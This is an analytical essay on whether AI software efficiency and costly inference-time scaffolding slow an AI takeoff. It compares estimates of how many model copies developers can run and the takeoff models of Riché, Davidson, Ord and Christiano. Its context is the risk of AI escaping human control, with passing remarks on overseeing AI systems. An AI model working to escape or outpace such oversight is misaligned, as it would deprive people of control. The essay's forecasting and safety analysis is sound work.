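# Does work on AI software efficiency and inference-time scaffolding make AI safer?

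## Training, inference and the number of copies a developer can run

AI software efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of computation produces. Researchers raise it by finding better algorithms, preparing better training data, or making better use of existing models. Much of the work on existing models goes into scaffolding, which consists of programs, prompts and tools that let a model work on a task in many steps or as many copies, but scaffolding also increases the computation needed for each use.

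People who fear that very capable AI could escape human control disagree about whether to welcome this work. If a scaffold lets an existing model do a job that would otherwise have waited for the next, larger model, the capability arrives sooner, which most people in the dispute consider a drawback. But the scaffolded model is expensive to run and does much of its thinking in written steps, so at first less of it can be run, and people can read more of what it does. Some conclude that it would be better for powerful AI to arrive in this form than to be cheap from the start. Others reply that costs fall, methods spread, and the lasting effect is less time to prepare. How much the cost of inference matters depends on how many copies of a new model its developer can run.

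### Terms

A language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens (words or fragments of words), using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model that the developer Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but activates only 23.4 billion of them for any one token, and the computation per token depends mainly on the active parameters.

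Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time somebody runs it. The unit for both is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Because these quantities vary widely, writers count them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so 2 OOM is a factor of 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains in software efficiency: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

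A simple scaffold (also called a harness) for repairing software generates twenty candidate fixes with a model, runs the project's tests on each, and keeps one that passes. A language model agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it pursue a task over many steps. For example, it may read the files, edit one, run the tests, check what failed and try again. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a mature agent as one that works on its own for hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, and asks for clarification when it needs to. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before its answer. To multiply 17 by 24, it may write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68 before answering 408, and each token of that reasoning uses inference compute.

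Chain of thought and repeated sampling use extra inference compute to reach performance that a better-trained model could reach without it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists two techniques that instead use more training compute to reduce inference compute. In overtraining, a developer trains a smaller model on more data than would be best if only training compute mattered. In distillation, a developer trains a model to give directly the answers that the same model or another one reached with much more inference compute. The exchange rate between training and inference compute is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference compute that replace one OOM of training compute at equal performance.

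An overhang is a stock of available but unused improvement that somebody could use up quickly later. If factories kept making chips for five years while nobody trained a larger model, the first developer to resume could make a large jump at once. Some writers use the word more narrowly, to mean that inference is cheap compared with training. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog argued that this gap in cost deserves notice because a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model's weights (its parameters) running a great deal of it. But the commenter added that small changes in the gap should have little effect on decisions, and that the absolute price of inference matters more.

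Takeoff is the period in which AI that can do most research speeds up AI progress, and takeoff speed is the rate of improvement during that period. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes a well-known estimate of four years between AI that can do 20% of human tasks and AI that can do all of them.

### From training tokens to running copies

The hardware used to train a model can run a very large number of copies of it as soon as training ends. Lukas Finnveden worked out the size of this training/inference asymmetry in a 2023 post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*.

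Let c be the computation needed to run the model on one token, roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training takes about 3c per token, because the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes c, and the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about 2c. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a paper on telling training from inference by a chip's power draw, gives the same three-to-one ratio for energy and treats it as a constraint that nobody can evade without leaving out the updates that make the workload training.

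A developer who trains on D tokens therefore spends 3cD. If the run lasts T seconds, the hardware delivers 3cD/T FLOP every second. After the run, the developer can turn the same hardware over to inference, where a token costs only c:

tokens per second = (3cD / T) ÷ c = 3D / T

The term c cancels, so the result doesn't depend on the size of the model or the make of the chips. The result is less surprising given that the hardware already had to run a huge number of copies in parallel during training to get through D tokens in T seconds. Inference drops the backward pass, which only triples the rate.

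Finnveden writes the same rule as 3mp/N, for a model with p parameters, m training tokens per parameter and a training run of N seconds. He sets m to 20, which the developers of the 2022 model Chinchilla found to be about the best ratio for a fixed training budget. A model with 10^14 parameters would then need 2 × 10^15 training tokens. Multiplying that by three and dividing by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives about 200 million tokens a second. A model with ten times the parameters would need ten times the data, which raises the figure to 2 billion.

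Both examples describe models much larger than anyone had trained. Finnveden wanted a lower bound that didn't depend on guessing the size of a future model, so he argued from the world's stock of chips. If human-level AI takes a very large training run, the hardware used for that run can support many copies. If it takes only a small run, most of the world's chips will be outside that run, and people will want to rent them. He therefore assumed a run that used a large share of the world's hardware for a year, and estimated how many tokens that share could then produce. He put the 2023 stock of graphics chips and Google's TPUs at 4 × 10^21 FLOP a second and assumed the run used a quarter of it, or 10^21. He also doubled the compute needed to run a model to 4 FLOP per parameter, because chips in practice reach perhaps half their rated speed.

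That hardware supplies 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Training a model with p parameters takes 3 × 4 × 20 × p² FLOP, so a year's supply is enough to train one with about 1.1 × 10^13 parameters. (The post's last line gives 1.6 × 10^13, an error that does not affect its answer.) Each token then takes 4 × 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP, so at 10^21 FLOP a second the hardware can generate about 23 million tokens a second. That is enough for roughly 500,000 streams of text at 50 tokens a second each. A smaller model would need less compute per token, so the same quarter of the world's chips could run more streams.

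The floor on tokens per second rises only with the square root of the hardware, because a developer with more compute also trains a larger model, which takes more compute to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's working stock at the end of 2025 at about 12 million H100-equivalents (an H100 is an Nvidia chip capable of about 10^15 FLOP a second), assuming chips take two quarters to go from sale to use. That is three times Finnveden's figure, and it raises the floor to just under 40 million tokens a second. On the same assumptions, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together held 20% to 30% of the world total, so a training run of the kind Finnveden imagined would use all three companies' compute for a year.

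Real runs are far smaller, but the formula still gives large numbers for them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection pretrained Beam, its first open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using one cluster of 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. Three times that many tokens over 1.9 million seconds is about 38 million tokens a second, or 750,000 streams at 50 tokens a second each.

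### What raises and lowers the count

Training a model on more data requires more hardware, which the developer can then use to run more copies of the model. If training time is fixed, doubling the data doubles the number of chips needed for training but not the compute needed to run each copy, so the developer can run twice as many copies. Doubling the model's parameters while keeping the data fixed doubles the compute needed both to train the model and to run it, so the number of copies stays the same. Halving the training time also doubles the number of copies, because it requires twice as many chips.

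Since 2023, developers have greatly increased the amount of training data they use per parameter. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites a more extreme case, the small model Qwen2-0.5B, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla amount. Developers do this for commercial reasons, because training a smaller model on more data pays for itself over the model's life when they expect heavy use. The supply of useful text limits this approach. Finnveden therefore made his conclusion conditional on sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each token. If a method let a model learn as much from a hundredth of the data, its developer could run only a hundredth as many copies on the cluster that trained it.

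Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether its attempts succeed, complicates the formula. Much of the computation in that stage is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts. Beam's reinforcement learning also needed a bigger cluster than its pretraining, about 10,500 of the same chips for four weeks. If throughput scales with the number of chips, that cluster could generate about 64 million tokens a second.

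A scaffold works against all this. If it needs s times as many tokens to do the same piece of work, it divides the number of effective copies by s:

effective copies = 3D / (T × v × s)

where v is the speed of one stream in tokens per second. With a scaffold that multiplies token use by 100, Finnveden's 500,000 streams do the work of 5,000. This is the lever on which the argument for a slower takeoff rests. Gains in the efficiency of inference pull it back, since a model that costs a tenth as much to run gives ten times the copies on the same chips. In her or his model of automated research a writer can treat such gains as more workers, and Tadepalli does, comparing them to population growth among automated researchers.

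A developer also has to choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones. *Compute Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean's supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters running on a thousand specialised chips of a type he expected in 2027. The model takes up 5 of each chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory, and other overheads leave about 11 for the working memory that every stream needs. That leaves room for 440 streams per chip, or 440,000 in all, each at 45 tokens a second. If the developer instead spreads each instance over ten chips and gives it only ten streams, each stream runs at 1,350 tokens a second, but the cluster runs only 1,000 streams and total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Work that cannot be split among many copies will therefore get far less out of a cluster than one would expect from 3D/T.

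Models produced 30 to 40 tokens a second in 2023, and Finnveden was unsure whether speeds would rise or fall, because he expected larger models to slow them down and better hardware to speed them up. A later reviewer of his post reported that 100 tokens a second had become common for leading models, perhaps because the models had shrunk, and that specialized hardware could reach 1,000.

### Published estimates

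Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known early estimate of how many copies a developer could run in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which used biological comparisons to estimate that human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train around 2036 and 10^14 FLOP a second to run. The compute used for training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He wanted to show that AI no cleverer than people could still threaten civilisation if there were enough copies.

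Karnofsky's inputs are nearly the same as those in Finnveden's first example, where training takes 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP and each token takes 2 × 10^14. Yet Finnveden's 200 million tokens a second are enough for only 4 million streams at 50 tokens a second each. The counts differ because the two define a copy differently, and each of Karnofsky's copies gets enough computation for about one token every two seconds.

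Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, offered a rule of thumb from data on past language models: a single inference uses about the square root of the training compute in FLOP, with considerable scatter. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need about 10^13 FLOP per inference, so its training compute would be enough for 10^13 inferences. The rule fits Finnveden's algebra. For a model with p parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 120p² FLOP and generating a token takes 2p, which is about 0.18 times the square root of the training compute. The compute from a training run 100 times larger can therefore generate roughly ten times as many tokens with the resulting model. Villalobos and Atkinson note that the rule applies to a single inference. Over a model's lifetime, inference often uses far more compute in total than training,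 because people use the same model so many times.

In April 2024, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a LessWrong post by devrandom, used the hardware behind Llama 3 to estimate that a developer could run about a million copies of a model on the cluster that trained it. Meta had trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 24,000 H100 chips. One such chip could serve the finished model at 2,000 tokens a second, so the cluster could support 1.2 million streams at 40 tokens a second each. The post assumes that the ratio of training to inference compute will still hold for a model with human-level abilities. It adds that the overhang would be smaller if a collective of weaker models reached that level first and needed more hardware per instance.

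More recent estimates start from a developer's whole inference fleet and convert tokens into human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. Epoch assumed that inference reaches only 5% to 30% of the chips' peak speed, an allowance that 3D/T leaves out. It estimated about 19 trillion tokens a day from the hardware and ChatGPT's message counts. A person thinking at about 380 words a minute gets through 240,000 tokens in a working day, so those tokens would make 80 million workers. But on software tasks timed by the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for what takes a person an hour, which would make 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch's median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

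The newest estimate is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper applies Epoch's method to AI research. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day, and models produced an average of 500,000 tokens per run on a benchmark of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, and the paper gives an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way.

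Dean forecasts that in early 2027 the leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, rising to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of that year. His summary gives a figure of about a million copies. All these estimates are much closer together in tokens per second than in their headline figures.

| Estimate | Tokens per second | Published count | What one copy is |
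|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, lower bound | 23 million | 500,000 | a stream of 50 tokens a second |
| devrandom, Llama 3 cluster | 48 million | about 1 million | a stream of 40 tokens a second |
| Dean, early 2027 | 69 million | 300,000 | a stream of 230 tokens a second |
| Dean, late 2027 | 258 million | 600,000 | a stream of 430 tokens a second |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 220 million | 7 million | one person's working day, every day |
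| Chan and colleagues, OpenAI | 116 million | 20 million | one researcher's working day, every day |

The token rates differ by a factor of 11 and the counts by a factor of nearly 70. A continuous stream of 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which is the work of almost nine researchers at the rate used by Chan and colleagues.

That rate is the weakest part of their estimate. It comes from a benchmark that METR first released in 2024, and agents now use many more tokens on a problem. At GPT-5's rate of token use on METR's tasks, 10^13 tokens a day is equivalent to between 1 and 12 million researchers. The supply of tokens has probably grown too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total computing power at 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. A few million to a few tens of millions of researchers seems the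 best estimate for a leading developer today, and only for work that its models can do. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model will run millions of instances of it, at 10 to 100 times human speed.

But no developer would put the whole fleet on research. Inference Magazine guesses, very roughly, that AI companies use 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% to run experiments. Automated researchers would compete for computing power with the experiments needed to test their ideas, and the magazine argues that developers should run no copies unless those ideas are better than the best human's. That goes too far if the copies also write code and find faster ways to run the experiments. Still, even a tenth of the fleet would supply the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers, whereas the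 leading companies employ thousands.

It is much less certain that more copies can make up for less ability. Tadepalli objects to growth models in which enough weak researchers always equal one strong one, since they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work. One commenter on devrandom's post asked whether intelligence adds up across copies at all, and answered that combining many calls to a model had so far brought only modest gains. Others pointed out that a million identical copies share the same blind spots. The reply was that they can also share every lesson at once, because the developer can send one update to all of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts both the number of copies and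 their ability when it puts the growth of AI's total cognitive labour at 25-fold a year: 2.5-fold from more inference compute, and tenfold from more training compute and better algorithms, which mostly make each copy more able.

Finnveden's conclusion depends on larger numbers at least partly making up for lower ability, as he says in a footnote. If they do, AI will overtake human researchers in total output while one token of its work is still worth much less than one second of a researcher's thought. The later reviewer of his post doubted that the field had developed this way, because OpenAI's o1 and its successors had shown that more inference compute can raise the quality of a model's work, not just the amount. Finnveden replied that a model that reaches a good answer through a long series of weak steps is still doing a lot of mediocre thinking, and that people could probably supervise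 it if the steps stayed in English.

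## The case that costly inference slows the takeoff

If a developer can run millions of copies of a new model, it will have a larger research staff than any in history as soon as the model can do AI research. A scaffold that makes each copy more expensive to run would make that staff smaller. Maxime Riché built a small mathematical model around this idea in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, published on the forum LessWrong in November 2023. People were then debating a pause in AI development, and Riché worried that a pause that mainly held up software research would make the eventual takeoff faster.

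He considered only the steepest part of the takeoff because he thought most of the existential risk from AI falls around that time. He saw the default plan for getting through it as the one OpenAI had announced that year, which was to use trustworthy AI systems to oversee more capable ones. He thought the success of such a plan would depend heavily on how fast capability rises.

### Three pools and a threshold

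Riché measures capability by adding three logarithms:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment is the money a developer spends on a training run, and hardware efficiency is the number of FLOP per dollar. Because the terms are added in orders of magnitude (OOM), a tenfold gain in one has the same effect as a tenfold gain in another. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches 36 OOM, equivalent to 10^36 FLOP. Riché describes this as the point where AI can do roughly 90% of cognitive work.

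Riché treats the overhang in each of the three terms as a fixed pool that developers use up. The investment pool holds 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), so spending on a training run can grow at most 10,000-fold. The threshold is also fixed, so a developer who has drawn more from one pool by the start of takeoff must have drawn less from the others. If companies spend 100 times more on training than they otherwise would have, takeoff starts with 2 OOM more of hardware and software improvement still unused.

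Before takeoff, every pool drains by about 3.7% of what remains each year. Riché picked that rate so that takeoff would start close to 2040. Once it starts, AI does the research and the basic rate is 100 times higher, divided by a delay that differs between the pools. (A new supercomputer takes about 15 months to build, for example, and he sets the delay for investment at 10.) The takeoff speed, in OOM a year, is the sum over the three pools of

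initial size × fraction remaining × rate of use

For investment and hardware, the rate of use is the basic rate divided by the delay. For software, Riché also multiplies this quotient by a constant and by the fourth root of investment. The pools only shrink, so takeoff is fastest at the start.

Riché derives the fourth root from the training/inference asymmetry in two steps. First, a developer with 100 times the money trains on ten times as much data and can then run ten times as many copies. Second, he assumes that 100 times as many copies of one researcher do only ten times as much research, because clones think alike, so ten times as many copies do about 3.2 times as much. He considers this penalty mild and suited to a time when many easy improvements remain.

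### The effect of faster spending

Riché compared a baseline with a world in which developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff. The faster use raised the maximum takeoff speed from 25.5 to 28 OOM a year without the fourth-root term, and from 24 to 52 with it.

Riché calls these numbers "much more illustrative than predictive" and asks readers to look at the relative increase. He is right to, because 24 OOM a year would mean a doubling every four or five days. But the relative increase is also sensitive to his assumptions. Leaving more software undiscovered raises the speed by only 10% in the first comparison, so nearly all of the jump from 24 to 52 comes from running more copies. The size of that effect depends on an exponent he assumed. If 100 times as many copies did only about three times the research, instead of ten, the extra copies would raise the speed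 by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2.

The result also depends on when takeoff comes. If it is far off, spending on training will have reached its ceiling by then whether or not companies spend early. In that case, early spending gives people longer to study capable models without changing the takeoff speed. If takeoff is near, early spending means it starts with less of the investment pool left, more of the hardware and software pools left, and a larger training cluster. Riché had expected early investment to soften the takeoff, but changed his mind because of the model. He also became more favourable to work on software efficiency and to a strong open-source community, since most of its members cannot afford to scale up training and so work on software.

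### Ten researchers in 2029

Riché was most hopeful about scaffolds, but he never ran the model with one and instead gives an example in a footnote. Suppose that without massive scaffolding, developers could first run AI researchers in 2030, and could then run 10,000 in parallel. With massive scaffolding, they might run ten in 2029, each 1,000 times as expensive to run. He suggests that this could be safer. By his own rule, ten copies would do about 1/32 as much research as 10,000.

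The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, makes the same argument about reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. If a model needs 100 times the inference compute to match one that reached the same ability through training alone, the same chips can do only 1% as much work per day. The developer can run 1% as many systems at once, or the same number, each working 100 times more slowly. In the second case, systems that would have worked at 10 to 100 times human speed might be slower than people.

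The 1% is probably too low, on Ord's own figures. An earlier version of his paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb that 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of inference is worth about 0.7 OOM of training. Matching a scaffold that uses 100 times as much inference would then take a model with 1.4 OOM more training compute. Half of that increase would normally go into making the model larger, so it would cost about five times as much per token as the model inside the scaffold. The same chips could therefore serve about 5% as many tasks with the scaffold as with the larger model.

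Ord also argues that high running costs could slow the takeoff. If human-level ability came from training alone, the first systems to have it might cost much less to run than human workers. Their owner could deploy them at once and spend the large profits on chips to run more of them. Each tenfold increase in inference can raise the running cost by up to tenfold, which weakens that loop. For a time, a human-level system might even cost more than the person it could replace. Hardly anyone would use it for ordinary work, but safety researchers could study it, and policymakers could see it working before it had changed much. Ord admits that "human-level" is a loose term for systems that are far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, and suggests considering one job at a time.

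The number of first AI researchers would depend on how much hardware there is, and ten now looks far too few. Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million AI workers for OpenAI in 2025 would fall to 7,000 if each worker needed 1,000 times as much compute. If the company gave a tenth of its chips to research, it would have 700 AI researchers, which would be a useful addition to a staff of thousands but would not multiply it. That is roughly what Riché hoped for. But if each worker needed only 10 times as much compute, the same share of chips would supply 70,000 researchers.

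The 2029 example also has a gap. The model that would have arrived in 2030 can still arrive that year, and its developer can then run 10,000 cheap researchers just as before. Ten researchers working for a year would do little to change that. People would gain a year in which to study a real AI researcher, but the steep part of the takeoff might follow at nearly its old speed. Riché's formula doesn't capture this because it uses the speed at the start of takeoff as the maximum. With a scaffold, the number of researchers would rise as each became cheaper, so the fastest progress could come later. The amount of slowing therefore depends on how long the premium lasts.

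Developers may not pay the extra cost of inference for long if they distil the scaffolded model's answers into the next model and repeat the cycle. Ord thinks this could shorten the time to human-level AI, and that a company could do it internally without outsiders knowing. He was unsure whether it would work for language models, and in October 2025 he noted that nobody had yet seen a developer succeed with it.

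### Davidson's takeoff model

Riché took several of his numbers from a much more detailed model in Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year.

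Davidson's unit is effective compute, the FLOP used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the software. It grows when developers spend more, when a dollar buys more FLOP, or when algorithms improve. His best guess is that the later kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the earlier kind (4 OOM), though he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOM plausible.

He first estimates how quickly human effort alone would cross that gap. Effective compute would grow by about 0.7 OOM a year while developers could still devote a growing share of the world's chips to their largest training run, and by about 0.4 OOM a year after that. At those rates, crossing 4 OOM would take about eight years. In the full model, further bottlenecks lengthen this to 12 years, and having AI do a growing share of the research then shortens it to five. Across 10,000 simulations with varied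 inputs, the crossing took a median of about three years, and less than ten months in one simulation out of ten.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* put Davidson's model online, with settings that anyone can change. Riché used it to test his conclusion. He raised the growth in the share of world output that goes to AI compute, both before and after investors "wake up" to what AI is worth, and the takeoff became faster, as he had predicted. He says this isn't enough to show that his own model is right. The result is weak support even for the part about pools. In Davidson's model, growth in spending is one of three things that add up to the speed of takeoff, so raising it after investors wake up would speed up the takeoff even if no software had been left undiscovered.

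In fact the two models disagree about spending.

| | Riché | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff starts when | AI can do about 90% of cognitive work | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks |
| Spending on training | a pool of 4 OOM that drains slowly during takeoff | the share of the world's chips in the largest run can triple every year, up to a limit |
| Software progress | grows with the fourth root of investment | grows as AI automates research tasks, limited by the tasks it can't do and the compute for experiments |
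| Speed | 24 to 52 OOM a year at the peak | 4 OOM in about five years, as a best guess |

In Davidson's model, before AI does much of the research, software quality doubles about every 2.2 years, while the share of chips used in the largest run can triple in a single year. Developers can raise spending faster than any other input. Takeoff is therefore faster if that share is still small when takeoff starts, and raising the share beforehand leaves less room for a sudden jump. This is nearly the reverse of Riché's advice. Both can be right, because Riché's takeoff begins close to where Davidson's ends. By then, Davidson expects AI to be doing more than ten times the present amount of software research, and software quality to be doubling within a month. A monthly doubling is only about 3.6 OOM a year, a small fraction of Riché's 24.

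They also differ over the ten researchers of 2029. Davidson counts a task as automated only when there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it, so ten very expensive researchers would barely count. In his simulations, a shortage of compute for running AI systems rarely delays automation. His best guess is that human-level AI is far off and will need an enormous training run, and that by then the world could run trillions of copies. He allows that if human-level AI needs little training, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. Riché similarly finds short timelines less worrying because the asymmetry would be smaller, but adds that this is no reason to shorten them.

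### Chips outside the training run

Riché counts only the copies of the model that the training cluster can run. He expects better software to slow the takeoff partly because it lets takeoff start from a smaller training run on a smaller cluster. But as Finnveden pointed out, a smaller run leaves more of the world's chips free to rent, and each of them can run more copies of a smaller model. For a developer who can rent freely, a smaller run would therefore speed up the takeoff, the opposite of what the fourth-root term implies.

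This objection mostly doesn't apply to scaffolds, because they raise the cost of every copy wherever it runs. The case for scaffolds is therefore stronger than the case for software progress in general, but Riché's formula doesn't separate the two. Cheaper inference and costly scaffolds both use up his software pool, although the first increases the number of copies and the second reduces it. Riché acknowledges the difference in another footnote, where he writes that speeding up AI slows the takeoff only if it uses up relatively more of the software pool without increasing the asymmetry. The open-source work he views favourably doesn't clearly meet that condition, since people who work with open models have a strong incentive to make them cheap to run.

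A commenter on the post argued that Riché had underrated the benefits of spending early. The pool for investment isn't fixed, because the world's supply of AI chips limits training runs, and the money spent on producing those chips doubles every couple of years. Spending heavily now, on training or on research, leaves that supply less time to grow before takeoff. Riché replied that he would see whether he could easily correct this. The point also supports the case for scaffolds, because fewer chips would be available for a takeoff in 2029 than for one in 2030.

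### The cost of an earlier date

In his post, Riché considers whether faster progress now would lower the maximum speed of takeoff. He says that he doesn't judge whether faster progress would be good or bad, and that he leaves out the harm of an earlier takeoff, such as having less time for safety research. Anyone deciding whether to work on scaffolds would need to weigh that harm too.

In his example, extra inference brings the date forward by one year, but it could easily be more. By Ord's rule of thumb, 3 OOM of extra inference compute replaces about 2.1 OOM of training compute. Between 2020 and 2024, the compute that developers used to pretrain language models grew about fivefold a year, and at that pace 2.1 OOM takes three years. Better algorithms would shorten that time, while the slower growth that Ord reports since 2024 would lengthen it. Davidson thinks that extra inference could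 replace 1 to 3 OOM of the training compute needed for full automation, and including this in his model brings the date forward by about five years.

Davidson describes the wider tradeoff in a companion post of the same title. With the difficulty of human-level AI held constant, making the takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years. Conversely, a takeoff two years longer comes with full automation three years sooner and the first widely useful systems five years sooner. But he gets this result by varying how much harder full automation is than partial automation, which nobody can choose. The result is a warning that slow takeoffs tend to start early, but it doesn't estimate how much sooner any particular scaffold would bring these systems.

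Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what people can learn only from a working system. A few expensive AI systems that can do research would let safety teams test oversight methods on the kind of system they are meant for, and Ord's demonstration might persuade governments that had ignored forecasts. Work that doesn't need such a system, including much of security and lawmaking, loses the time and gains little.

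### If takeoff speed is the wrong target

Riché lists several ways his argument could fail. Takeoff speed may not matter much for whether people can align AI. Slowing takeoff may be impractical, since so many people already work on software efficiency that a few more would make little difference. Or takeoff may be so fast that a modest reduction wouldn't help; his example is someone who thinks it would have to be a million times slower before the odds improved. This last worry is hard to dismiss given his own figures. Halving a speed of 24 OOM a year lengthens the doubling time from four or five days to nine, which is still too short for people to oversee the process. The reduction helps only if takeoff is already slow enough for an extra month or year to be useful, as it would be in most of Davidson's simulations.

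He also suspects that he overestimated the asymmetry. One reason he gives is that the model assumes no diminishing returns to running more AI researchers, although its second square root does impose mild ones. Davidson found that the penalty for doing research in parallel was among the three inputs that mattered most for takeoff speed, so a harsher penalty could considerably shrink the effect Riché estimated. The other reason is that capability researchers were going to reduce the asymmetry anyway, through chain of thought, agents and what he calls corporations of agents. Events since then have supported this. Ord describes OpenAI's o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. If the market pays for expensive inference on its own, much of the benefit will come whether or not people who worry about AI risk help to build it. Riché had spent 33 hours on the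 post and warned that it was "possibly wrong in some important ways".

Another commenter questioned the whole approach, arguing that technical limits set the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls it. Governments or developers who could enforce a slower pace might go orders of magnitude slower than the technology allows, and a pause might help them gain that control. Davidson adds a similar caveat to his own forecast. He expects less than a year between human-level AI and superintelligence unless humanity chooses to go slower, "which we definitely should!"

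## The case that early work leaves less to be found later

Riché's fixed pools formalize a simpler idea, that an improvement people make today leaves one fewer to make later. Paul Christiano had applied this idea to language model agents three months earlier, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023). Christiano, who had helped start METR (then called ARC Evals), argued that the group should publish more of what it learned about agents, including the tasks it set them, their results and some details of how it built them. Some people who worried about AI risk objected that this would help others build better agents. He answered in part that faster progress on agents does less harm than it seems to, because it leaves less progress to be made later, which makes up for some of the lost time.

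### One day now for half a day later

In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano argued that if they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a good deal to what AI could do overall, then easy improvements to agents were accumulating. Once agents looked profitable, companies would invest heavily and make those improvements quickly. He called these improvements "dry tinder". Working on agents early would leave fewer of them to be made later.

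He guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day now, they would slow later progress by about half a day, though he was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days. Part of the slowdown would come from developers having already made general improvements to agents. The rest would come from their having already fitted agents to particular industries, which somebody has to do before selling a useful product there.

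Getting half a day back for a whole one still loses time overall, but the trade can be worthwhile if later time is more useful. Let c be the share of the lost time that comes back, and let v be the value of a later day measured in present days. Speeding up by one day costs one present day and returns c later days:

net value = c × v − 1

The result is positive only if v is greater than 1/c. Christiano's guess for v was about 2.

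| Share of time given back (c) | Later time must be worth more than | Net value if later time is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times present time | a loss of 0.8 days |
| 0.5 | 2 times | zero |
| 0.9 | about 1.1 times | a gain of 0.8 days |

His two figures cancel exactly, which fits his description of the sign as ambiguous. If c is 0, the bottom of his range, no premium on later time is large enough.

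The factor of 2 was Christiano's guess for technical research, and he thought it could often be much higher. He expected far more people to work on safety once AI systems became risky, and to do better work because they could study failures in systems close to the ones they worried about. He thought the factor was larger for policy, because governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. He considered one extra day for policy work in 2023 far better than two a few years earlier, and expected several more doublings. Two more doublings would make v equal to 4, and a c of 0.25 would then be enough to break even. Policy research had grown in both amount and quality, so he found it implausible that most of the useful work came from altruists who would work just as hard whatever AI could do, as one objection holds.

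The value of v depends on when the time comes back, which a single figure leaves out. If developers would have made the easy improvements to agents by 2025 anyway, the half-day comes back around then, when a day may be worth only a little more than in 2023. The trade is best for improvements that would otherwise have waited until AI was very powerful, but improvements that companies can sell are unlikely to wait that long. In Davidson's simulations, the trade gives up five years for a takeoff that is two years longer, so c is 0.4 and later time has to be worth 2.5 times as much as the time given up.

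### Why the average is zero

Christiano adds in a footnote that c must average zero over all forms of progress, because if everything that drives AI moved forward by one day, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner. If c is above zero for some kinds of progress, it must be below zero for others. Suppose that software and hardware each account for half of progress, and that c is 0.5 for software. Then c must be −0.5 for hardware, so a day's acceleration from better or more plentiful chips would bring powerful AI a day and a half closer.

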